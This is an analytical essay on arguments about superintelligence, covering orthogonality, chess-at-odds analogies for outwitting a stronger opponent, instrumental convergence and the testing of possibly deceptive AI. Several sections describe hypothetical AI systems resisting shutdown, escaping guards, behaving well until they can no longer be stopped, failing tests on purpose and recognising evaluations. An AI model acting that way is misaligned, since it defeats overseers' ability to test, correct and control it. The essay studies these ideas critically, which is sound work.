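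A definition of intelligence based on transistor counts is a definition by ability, because anyone can count a computer's transistors before knowing what it will achieve. But the count alone doesn't show that the computer can do anything in particular. That requires evidence about what people have managed to do with the extra transistors. Defining intelligence as power instead would immediately meet Thorstad's second demand, but then counting transistors would no longer show that intelligence had grown by a factor of 33 million.

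Any such number also depends on the scale. Legg and Hutter's scale stops at one, so an agent that scores 0.1 can become at most ten times more intelligent. Hutter shows that this ceiling is easy to remove. If *I* is an agent's intelligence on a scale from zero to one, then 1/(1 − *I*) has no upper limit. The same improvement in an agent can then be a 10% gain on the original scale, from 0.9 to 0.99, and a tenfold gain on the new one, from 10 to 100. So the claim that a machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a person has no definite meaning until its author names a scale, and even then one has to ask what the machine can do that the person can't.

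Thorstad finds a similar problem in an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that a designer's ability to create intelligent systems always grows in proportion to the designer's intelligence. Chalmers points out that Alan Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important, although the difference between their capacities was relatively small. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems. Chalmers could say that he means design ability rather than intelligence. But then the difference is no longer obviously small, since Turing's designs are good evidence that he was far better at designing than most people.

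### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon accuse the standard argument for existential risk from AI of equivocating, because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The conclusion is that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity in pursuit of its goal.

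Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so an agent with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On the standard view, it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. If its thinking is too narrow for that, they doubt it could think far enough beyond the game to become dangerous.

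*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly accuses Bostrom of using the word in three senses. According to the reviewer, the superpowers require competence at nearly all human cognitive tasks, a fast takeoff requires a single measurable quantity that can grow, and the paperclip goal is plausible only for an agent whose intelligence consists of prediction and planning. One commenter answered that a fast takeoff doesn't need a single quantity, because an AI could improve several abilities at once. The commenter also pointed out that people can be talented at moral philosophy and still have terrible desires.

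The best reply to Müller and Cannon is *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, by the mathematician Häggström (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could consider whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems, but its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal would almost always be a mistake. It might change its goal if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did and offered it a huge number of paperclips in return, but it would still be doing so for the sake of paperclips.

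The paperclip maker may therefore understand human ethics well without being motivated by it. A scholar of religion can likewise know a faith's rules on fasting better than most believers do and not follow them. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to reason about ethics better than people, if ethics is one of the domains of interest, but not to act on its conclusions. Müller and Cannon consider this possibility and reply that moral insight without moral motivation is an extra assumption that needs justification.

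Häggström agrees that his argument could fail if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if any such agent who knows them must act on them. A superintelligence would then give up making paperclips, unless morality happened to favour making them. He doubts that all three claims are true, but he admits "a bit of circularity" here, because by imagining an AI whose goal stays fixed he has partly assumed that they are not all true.

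*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values for a different reason. Intelligence evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This may well be true of animals. But the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and engineers might build an agent that didn't evolve this way. Even if every intelligent agent must have values, those values might differ from ours.

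Häggström's reply works as a defence of the argument's logic, but it gives no reason to think superintelligence is more likely. If "intelligent" just means good at achieving one's goals, then the orthogonality thesis is almost true by definition, because the definition doesn't mention any particular goals. The premise that a superintelligent agent is a realistic prospect still needs evidence.

### Three hard cases

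An average accountant whose mind ran a thousand times faster than normal would get through a year of thinking in less than nine hours, so she would fit the definition of a speed superintelligence. If she were arguing with a guard and he paused for five seconds, she would have 83 minutes to plan her next sentence. But waiting a minute for a reply, or for the result of an experiment, would feel like almost seventeen hours. Her speed doesn't guarantee that the guard will give in, or that she can prove a theorem she wouldn't have proved in a thousand years at normal speed. Whether she meets Bostrom's general definition depends on whether "performance" includes speed. In a timed examination she would finish long before everyone else, but without a time limit she might get the marks of an average accountant who had checked her work. She could fit more than four years of study into a forty-hour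 week, and might become far more able as a result, depending on how well she learns.

A million copies of a competent engineer can do a million hours of engineering every hour, so they could check every part of an enormous design by tomorrow. But they all start with the same knowledge, so if the original engineer misunderstands metal fatigue, they all do. They also can't speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet, where a person who is ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Hutter points out that adding more minds doesn't make any of them more intelligent, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part. A collective superintelligence must also, by definition,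 excel in many very general domains, and a million engineers may excel only at engineering.

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter used four lists of significant advances to measure scientists' output, and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total output hardly changed. The commenter blamed poor organisation. Another, who had published some of the early experiments on graphene, said that the easy experiments had been used up, and doubted that science would advance as fast today if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The lists are weak evidence, since their compilers may have picked a similar number of highlights from each period. Still, it isn't safe to assume that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

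A large company can design an airliner, which no single person could do. But under the EA Forum's definition, no existing company is a collective superintelligence, because it would have to be vastly better than every current cognitive system, including itself. Companies also aren't better than individuals at everything. If a company needs a joke or a short proof, it usually gets whatever its best employee can come up with. Companies can also be slow. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone steals chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than any other person could, and the company contributes only through procedures that it may have spent months working out. A company with a hundred thousand capable employees can still launch a product that nobody wants, or lose its market to a much smaller rival. Defining a great company as one that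 always beats its rivals wouldn't help an investor decide which shares to buy.

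## Predicting an agent more capable than its predictor

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, a result listed in *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov. A programmer who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could have beaten Kasparov by playing those moves. So they can't have known how Deep Blue would win, but they had good reason to think it might win.

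Anyone who forecasts what a superintelligence would do can't know its plan in detail, because a person who could work out the whole plan would be equally good at planning. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

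### The chess argument

Yudkowsky, who named the problem after Vinge, thinks Campbell's verdict is too gloomy. He argues that we can often predict the result of a better player's moves even though we can't predict the moves.

The first half of his argument is that someone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves. If she could, she could play equally well by making the predicted moves herself. She may still predict some moves, such as the obvious recapture of a piece. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to people without a machine to help them, since anyone can predict a program's moves by running a second copy of it.

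Deep Blue's programmers knew that it picked whichever move it estimated would give it the best chance of winning, because they wrote the program. If it also made these estimates better than its opponent did, it would probably win. Both premises are necessary, because an equally strong program written to lose would usually lose.

Hard-to-predict moves are not in themselves evidence of skill, since a beginner's moves are hard to predict too. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) examined chess programs that developers had weakened to give ordinary players a fair game, and found that a program can match people's results without making the moves people make. The forecast that Deep Blue will win therefore has to rest on its aim and its measured strength.

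We can be sure of the result of Deep Blue's game without being sure of its moves, even though the moves produce the result. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, you say how probable you think each possible move would be if Deep Blue were playing, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Suppose ten times in a game there are two plausible moves, one good and one fatal, and you can't tell which is which, so you give each a probability of 50%. If Deep Blue can tell, it survives all ten choices, whereas RandomBlue has a one in 1,024 chance of surviving them. A surprising move is therefore a sign that you have missed something if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

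### Why the forecast works in chess

Chess players' Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose, are good evidence of who is better before a game starts. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, her expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a rating of 3700 for Stockfish, a leading chess program, and 2882 for the human record. With a difference of 818 points, Stockfish's expected score is about 0.99. The formula is crude for such large differences, but the evidence that Stockfish is better comes from games it has already played, not from defining it as the player that wins.

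Earlier chess games are a good guide to the next one because the games are so similar. The rules stay the same, both sides start with the same pieces, and neither player can add a queen or switch the other off. But a superintelligence has no track record in contests with its keepers, the two sides don't start with equal resources, and either might do something the other didn't know was possible.

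A fair start and fixed rules aren't enough either. Noughts and crosses has both, but a superintelligence couldn't beat Hutter's child, who has learned the optimal strategy. *Vingean uncertainty* allows for this, saying that superhuman play is impossible in a game so simple and closed that people already know the best play. Chess is finite, so it also has an optimal strategy, but nobody knows it. Extra skill helps only while the weaker side still makes mistakes that matter. Some real situations resemble noughts and crosses in this respect. A guard who doesn't have the key can't unlock the door, however persuasive the prisoner is, though the prisoner may find another way out.

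### Chess at odds

Chess players of very unequal strength sometimes play at odds, meaning the stronger one starts without one or more pieces. These games show how much missing material a given advantage in skill can make up for.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal, whose rating was only about 1100, played Stockfish at full strength. With equal material, the rating formula gave titotal about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Each side won two games when Stockfish was missing both bishops. Removing a rook helped much less, and titotal lost about twenty games before drawing one and needed about thirty more to win.

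titotal's method was to exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual count, where a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, a player who is a queen ahead starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18 and the lead is 50%. The extra rook was less useful because a rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game, by which time Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

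titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight don't matter because one can't expect to win against a superior opponent. titotal can expect to win, given an extra queen.

However, Stockfish isn't designed for games at odds. It searches for moves that work against an opponent who makes no mistakes. When it is a queen down, every move loses against such an opponent, so it has little basis for preferring one that would confuse a human. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* beat a later version of Stockfish at rook odds on the first try. But the same player lost badly to LeelaQueenOdds, a program that starts without its queen and models its opponents as good but fallible.

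LeelaQueenOdds is one of several programs that volunteers have adapted from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes one of their improvements. In an ordinary search, the longer the engine looks, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. Joshi's version stops adjusting the opponent's replies after a set number of visits to a position, so the imagined opponent keeps making mistakes at the same rate while the engine searches its own moves more deeply. Joshi tested both versions at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, the engine won 23% of games when it looked at 100 positions per move, 35% at 800 and only 25% at 20,000. With Joshi's version, it won 37%, 58% and 82%.

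So with ordinary search, more thinking time eventually made the engine worse at beating a weaker opponent. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, saw the same effect at knight odds. He writes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that a deep search rates every move as hopeless, and the engine then plays whichever move would delay defeat longest against a program like Stockfish.

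Results against grandmasters have changed quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches played at knight odds, mostly with fast time limits. In March 2024 David Navara beat the first version by six wins to two, with two draws. In December Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, won one game, drew seven and lost six. The main difference was that the developers had since trained a neural network specifically for odds games.

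The size of the handicap still makes a great difference. Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion, has played many games against these programs at ten minutes per game plus three seconds per move. In a January 2025 post earlier in the same discussion, Kaufman gave Benjamin's score as 94% at queen odds and 28% at rook odds. At knight odds Benjamin had won 1 game, drawn 14 and lost 62, a score of about 10%. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, did little better at three minutes plus two seconds per move. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. At queen odds, in even faster games, he drew the match.

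Slower games favour the human player. In November 2025, club players and masters in Jerusalem played 31 games at rook odds with ninety minutes each, against an engine that moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine won eighteen, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. In fast games at the same odds, against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, its results corresponded to 2909, almost 600 points higher, though the two groups of opponents were very different.

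In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to make a winning score over thirty consecutive fast games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest speed the rules allowed. Only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

### Starting with few resources

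These results show that skill can make up for a large shortage of material. How large a shortage depends on the opponent, the time available and how well the stronger side understands its opponent's mistakes. There is a limit, since under the rules a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone. At least in chess, then, the shortage that skill can overcome is finite and measurable, and someone who says that a superintelligence would be smart enough to overcome any shortage of resources is treating it as infinite.

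The developers of the odds programs chose settings by repeatedly testing the programs against engines that imitate human grandmasters. By December 2025 the programs had played over a million games online, and their operators regularly removed openings that had gone badly, which made the programs gradually stronger. An AI that plans to escape from a laboratory might learn a lot about people from books and conversations, but it wouldn't get a million attempts to escape from the same guards. It might also misjudge them. In the match against Benjamin, the engine did poorly on the first day. Its operators decided that he had time to see more than they had assumed, and raised the engine's limit from 20,000 nodes to 30,000. The engine won the rest of the match by one game, although Kaufman says this may have been luck.

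The weaker side also has to know how to use its advantage. When titotal was a child, titotal's father could play without a queen and still win, because titotal kept losing pieces by accident. titotal also quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points to an international master and perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old. Similarly, a government with an army and every power station in the country has an enormous advantage over an AI on a single server, but only if the government learns of the conflict in time and its officials agree on what to do.

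titotal doesn't claim that chess gives an exchange rate between intelligence and resources in the real world. Real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and people who change sides, and titotal thinks all of these favour the more intelligent party. On the other hand, the shortage could be much worse than a queen, since an AI that people discovered early would depend on them for electricity while the world's armies prepared to attack it. One reader objected that a hostile AI wouldn't let anyone discover it until it had already secured victory. Another pointed out that in strategy games the computer often gets far more resources than the human player, who still wins. The first reader assumes that the AI can keep its secret, and for that one needs evidence about how well AI systems conceal things and how well people detect it.

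### Predicting means without knowing ends

Even when nobody can predict an odds program's next move, players can predict that it will avoid equal exchanges. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. Keeping pieces on the board helps with almost any plan, so players can predict this behavior without knowing the program's plan.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for nearly every goal, so a capable agent will probably use them even if we don't know its final goals. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. If we saw superconducting cables in it, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for.

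MIRI's *The Problem* applies this to AI. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal, and has more resources and influence. In MIRI's example, an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in its way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be, and so are people who want to shut it down. Even without a survival instinct, the AI has a reason to prevent this, because it can't move the ball once it is shut down.

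This prediction assumes, first, that the agent has a goal that extends well into the future. MIRI argues that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals. That is plausible, but goals can have limits. An agent that wants only to finish a report by Friday, within a fixed budget, has much less use for power next year.

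The agent must also know about the means of achieving its goal. MIRI uses Stockfish as an example of a program that pursues its goal relentlessly. But Stockfish does nothing to stop its user from closing the program mid-game, because it considers only moves on the board. It could become much better at chess and still do nothing to prevent this. The prediction therefore applies only to an agent that knows about computers, people and its own situation.

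Finally, the benefits of the means must outweigh the drawbacks. A small shipping company would benefit from owning a port, but it doesn't try to seize one. Similarly, an AI that people could easily defeat might get more of what it wants by being useful to them. So instrumental convergence may predict that a weak agent will cooperate, whether its final goal is harmless or not.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

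This makes it hard to test whether an AI is safe. Critics of Bostrom suggest keeping an AI in a simulated environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI might behave well until people could no longer stop it and then act against them, which he calls a treacherous turn. It might even fail some tests on purpose so that nobody worries about its abilities.

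Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares this reply to one in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that God probably doesn't exist because some suffering seems to serve no greater good, and so probably serves none. A well-known example is a deer that dies unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that we know too little to draw this conclusion. We have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of are representative of all that exist, so God may have a reason for the deer's suffering that we can't grasp.

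Sceptical theists and Bostrom both argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem when a far superior mind may have purposes we don't understand. Sceptical theists argue that suffering may have a point even if it seems pointless, and Bostrom argues that an AI may be unsafe even if its behaviour seems safe.

Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. A sceptical theist who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree cannot know whether it would be right to help, because God may have an unknown reason to allow the suffering. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may raise a similar problem, although only for our dealings with AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, a self-driving car or IBM's question-answering system Watson might already be doing so.

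Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. The first is a reductio ad absurdum. The treacherous turn commits us to suspecting Watson of hiding its intelligence, which is absurd, so the idea needs revising. Engineers have always relied on tests, with reasonable success. He also compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. On this view, AI may still be dangerous, but careful testing counts as evidence of safety.

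The second conclusion is an a fortiori argument, meaning that Bostrom's reasons support a stronger claim than the one he makes. If we can't tell what a superintelligence is planning, we should be more worried than Bostrom is, stop all AI research, and hope that no system has already passed the point of deception. The benefits of AI wouldn't be a reason to continue, because we couldn't tell whether an AI that helps us now would be good for us in the long run.

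Danaher's underlying complaint is about "modal standards", the standards for claims about what is possible or probable for a superintelligence. He suspects the debate has an "absurdly low modal standard", because a merely possible scenario can gain great practical importance once someone attributes it to a superintelligence.

### How much good behaviour proves

The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the reductio. The sun rises whether or not anyone is watching, but an AI might be able to recognise a test and could have a motive to behave differently during it. We can therefore distrust its test results without doubting induction in general, just as we can distrust a restaurant's perfect inspection record if its staff know what the hygiene inspector looks like.

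Tests can still be useful when an AI might be deceptive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and that a friendly AI would pass every test. If a hostile AI would also pass every test, the chance that the AI is hostile remains 10% after any number of passes. If a hostile AI instead has a 1% chance of failing each test, independently of the others, it has about a 37% chance of passing a hundred. An AI that passes all hundred then has about a 4% chance of being hostile, and one that passes five hundred has less than a 0.1% chance. In practice, the tests may be so similar that a hostile AI that can pass one can pass them all, in which case the extra tests add little evidence.

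Bostrom's reply therefore rules out testing completely only if a hostile AI never reveals its hostility, which is a strong claim about its abilities. The a fortiori argument relies on the same claim. Even if the claim is true, passing a test doesn't make an AI more likely to be hostile, so the case for stopping all research depends heavily on how likely hostility was before the test.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model showed more frequent signs of recognising evaluations as its training progressed. This weakens the reductio, because it is no longer absurd to suspect that an AI can tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may not be hiding anything, but its good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. For the same reason, the finding gives the a fortiori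 argument some support. But it also counts against the claim that we can know nothing about what such a system is doing, since the researchers detected the change.

AI systems have also revealed their deception by mistake. According to MIRI, a model that Anthropic had trained with secret instructions in 2024 kept them secret during evaluations, but reasoned incompetently about when to lie. MIRI expects later systems to reason better about this. If so, they will be less likely to slip in each test, and passing the same number of tests will be less reassuring. Researchers can estimate the chance of a slip for existing systems by training models to hide something and counting how often testers find it. This would give the debate a higher standard than mere possibility.

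## From physically possible to probable

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published calculations showing that a rocket with liquid fuel could reach orbit. He was right, but his calculations didn't show that anyone could make the engines, that a government would pay for them, or that the first satellite would go up in 1957. People make claims of the same four strengths about superintelligence:

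1. It is physically possible, because no law of nature rules it out.
2. It is feasible, because people could build it from where they now stand.
3. Somebody will build it.
4. Somebody will build it within a stated time, such as twenty years.

The last claim implies the other three, but not the reverse. Showing that something is physically possible requires an argument from physics or an example of something similar enough. Showing that it is feasible requires saying which parts already exist, what researchers still have to discover, and roughly what it would cost. Even that doesn't show that anyone will build it, which also depends on money, motives and laws. Engineers know how to build a supersonic airliner, but no airline has flown one since Concorde retired in 2003. Predicting when something will be built also requires evidence about the speed of progress. When work on Cologne Cathedral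 began in 1248, a prediction that it would one day be finished would have been right, but the work took 632 years.

Suppose superintelligence has a 99% chance of being physically possible, a 90% chance of being feasible if it is possible, and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if it is feasible. Suppose also that, if somebody builds it, there is a 30% chance that they do so within twenty years. The overall chance of superintelligence within twenty years is then 21.4%. Certainty that it is physically possible would raise this only to 21.6%.

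### The AI Impacts argument

*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, argues in ten steps, starting from the existence of human brains, that somebody will probably create superhuman AI. It defines superhuman AI as a set of AI systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and do substantially better at some. A superintelligence would have to do much better at nearly all tasks, so even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that superintelligence will probably be created.

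The argument starts with brains, which show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. A single brain doesn't quite show this, since nobody is at once a leading surgeon, poet and tax lawyer, and perhaps one brain can master only one career. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example. Together, people can do any task as well as the best person at it, and the cost of a task is the labour of whoever does it.

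The second step is that we know of no reason to think brains are close to the limit. People are far from perfect at Go, for example, although they already play noughts and crosses perfectly. They also can't do much better at choosing lunch from a menu, but a machine might at least choose faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts admits that it hasn't seen a careful account of how much room for improvement there is.

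The technology writer Kevin Kelly challenges this step in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the limit of intelligence. He says no physical quantity is infinite, as far as we know, so intelligence is probably finite too. But a finite limit could still be far above human ability, and in chess it is clearly higher. Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs. Various machines can outdo a person at running, lifting or cutting, but no single machine beats the average person at everything, and he expects the same of artificial minds. This doesn't weaken the AI Impacts argument, because a set of specialised systems would count as superhuman, but it is a more serious objection to the idea of one agent that is better than people at nearly everything.

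The third step lists advantages that machines have over brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run two billion cycles a second. A computer can also fill a warehouse, and its owners can copy and edit its software. A processor cycle isn't a thought, so these figures don't measure how much faster a machine would think. But they make it hard to believe that brains are the best thinking machines physics allows. AI Impacts needs only that for its fourth step, which is that superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible.

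The fifth step, from possible to feasible, doesn't follow automatically, as AI Impacts points out. The water in Niagara Falls has just moved through one exact sequence of positions over ten minutes, so that sequence is physically possible, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. One reason is that a small error in where the water starts soon becomes a large one. Another is that "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" identifies the arrangement without specifying where each drop goes. AI Impacts compares this to a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters. Checking whether a file produces a given string is easy, but finding a file that does can be practically impossible.

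AI Impacts says, without explaining why, that these problems don't appear to apply to superhuman AI. It concludes that the physical possibility of superhuman AI strongly suggests that it is feasible, unless there is some other obstacle. One possible reason the problems don't apply is that Niagara is hard to reproduce only because the target is so specific. Anyone with a pump can make a waterfall, and perhaps many different programs would be superintelligent. But nobody knows how rare such programs are. If they are extremely rare, we might be able to recognise a superintelligence by testing it and still never find one, as with the hash function.

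People already create human brains by having children. AI Impacts accepts that this doesn't show they can create a different kind of mind, since parents don't need to know how a brain works. Its sixth step is more useful because it gives direct evidence about machines that people have built. Existing AI systems recognise images and write much as people do, so it would be surprising if human-level performance needed completely different methods. This evidence gets stronger as the machines improve, though AI Impacts says it supports feasibility only weakly.

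Even people who know the difference between "possible" and "feasible" can confuse the two. When AI Impacts (2022) first published the argument, the heading above these steps said that superhuman AI was very likely to be "physically possible". In a later version, the heading says "physically feasible", but the steps are the same.

The last three steps are about incentives. Superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and its makers could probably keep a substantial part of that value, as other software companies do. AI Impacts therefore expects somebody to make it, but warns that social or legal consequences could cancel out the incentive. Something like this has happened with human cloning. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have since cloned monkeys, but many countries forbid cloning people, and there is no credible report that anyone has done it. However,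 the market for cloned people is tiny compared with the market for labour, so a ban on superhuman AI would face far more pressure. The argument's conclusion is that somebody will create superhuman AI at some point, with no date specified.

### Designs that nobody can build yet

A brain is an existence proof, an example that shows a kind of thing is possible but not how to make it. Birds, for instance, had shown for thousands of years that something heavier than air can fly. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a method called exploratory engineering that goes further. In this method, an engineer designs a machine that nobody can make yet, relies only on well-established physics, leaves wide margins for error, and calculates what the machine could do. If the calculations are right, a machine at least that good is physically possible.

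Sometimes engineers build a machine soon after theory shows that it is possible. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation given the right instructions, and worked out the limits of such machines. Twelve years later, engineers in Manchester ran the first program stored in the memory of an electronic computer. They could use valves and cathode-ray tubes that factories were already making for radio and radar.

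Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) described machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. Cells are an existence proof of a sort, since they assemble proteins in a similar way. But more than thirty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and some chemists deny that one could work. The main difference from Turing's case is that the parts weren't available. To build the first molecular assembler, engineers would need tools that can place molecules reliably, and an assembler consists mostly of such tools.

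There is no design for a superintelligence that engineers could check in this way. The closest thing is AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls a sound and complete mathematical model for a superintelligent agent. AIXI receives observations and rewards, and chooses actions. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. It uses these programs to predict the results of each possible action, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can score higher than AIXI on Hutter's scale of intelligence.

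No computer can run AIXI, however much time and memory it has. There are infinitely many programs to consider, some of them never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. A limited version called AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length, but each extra bit of length doubles their number. If the limit is 1,000 bits, enough to store about 125 letters of text, there are around 10³⁰¹ programs, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

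*Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* treats the study of agents like AIXI as exploratory engineering. This can help answer questions about behavior, such as what an agent would do if it cared only about its reward. But Drexler's designs have to respect the limits of real materials, whereas AIXI ignores the limit that matters most here, computing power. Similarly, it is easy to describe a perfect chess player, who examines every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the best, but that description doesn't explain how to find a good move in three minutes.

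LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* adds that AIXI treats its own reasoning as separate from the world, connected to it only through incoming observations and outgoing actions. A real computer is a physical object that can overheat or lose power, and an approximation of AIXI might not account for how damage to the computer would affect its reasoning. AIXI shows that one can define a best possible agent without contradiction. But nobody could build it even with unlimited resources, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence is physically possible. The brain is much better evidence for that.

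### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof and must supply strong evidence before anyone gives their claim much credence. They predict that machine intelligence will grow at least exponentially until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability (its probability before we look at the particular evidence for it). So it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that our evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. This is close to Danaher's complaint about low modal standards.

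Thorstad thinks the prior is low partly because fast growth seldom lasts. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and the projections Thorstad cites show it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. He also gives reasons specific to research, such as good ideas becoming harder to find.

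He calculates that if intelligence grew by only 2% a year, it would still increase a thousandfold in almost 350 years. So someone who expects ordinary research to produce a superintelligence after a century or two doesn't have to argue for hyperfast growth, though they still need evidence that the research will continue and succeed.

One reply is that the prior depends on the reference class, the set of past cases we compare the new one with. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky agrees that "too wild" is a reasonable first reaction to the claim that AI will transform the world this century. He suggests that people who react this way usually have some reference class in mind. For example, if a founder says her company will be the next Google, we think of the many start-ups that didn't become Google. But AI belongs to several classes. If we treat this century as one of the 1,000 to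 100,000 that humanity might have in total, the prior that it is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If we extend the long-term acceleration of the world economy, we get explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

Karnofsky also uses a forecast based on how long people have been trying to build AI. The simplest method is Laplace's rule, under which the chance of success on the next try after *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as a try, this gives about a 20% chance of AI with human-level general abilities between 2020 and 2036. However, the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* therefore sets the chance for the first try separately, using common sense and several reference classes. Its best estimate, according to Karnofsky, is 8% by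 2036 and 20% by 2100.

The class with the most weight in that report is ambitious goals in science and engineering that serious researchers are pursuing. In a summary, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave such a goal at least a 5% chance of success in the first fifty years. For AI, this led to a probability of at least 1% by 2036 and at least 7% by 2100. These priors are far higher than 1 in 1,000, but they are for AI that matches people, and Thorstad's doubts are about what happens after that.

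### Hanson and Yudkowsky on reference classes

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

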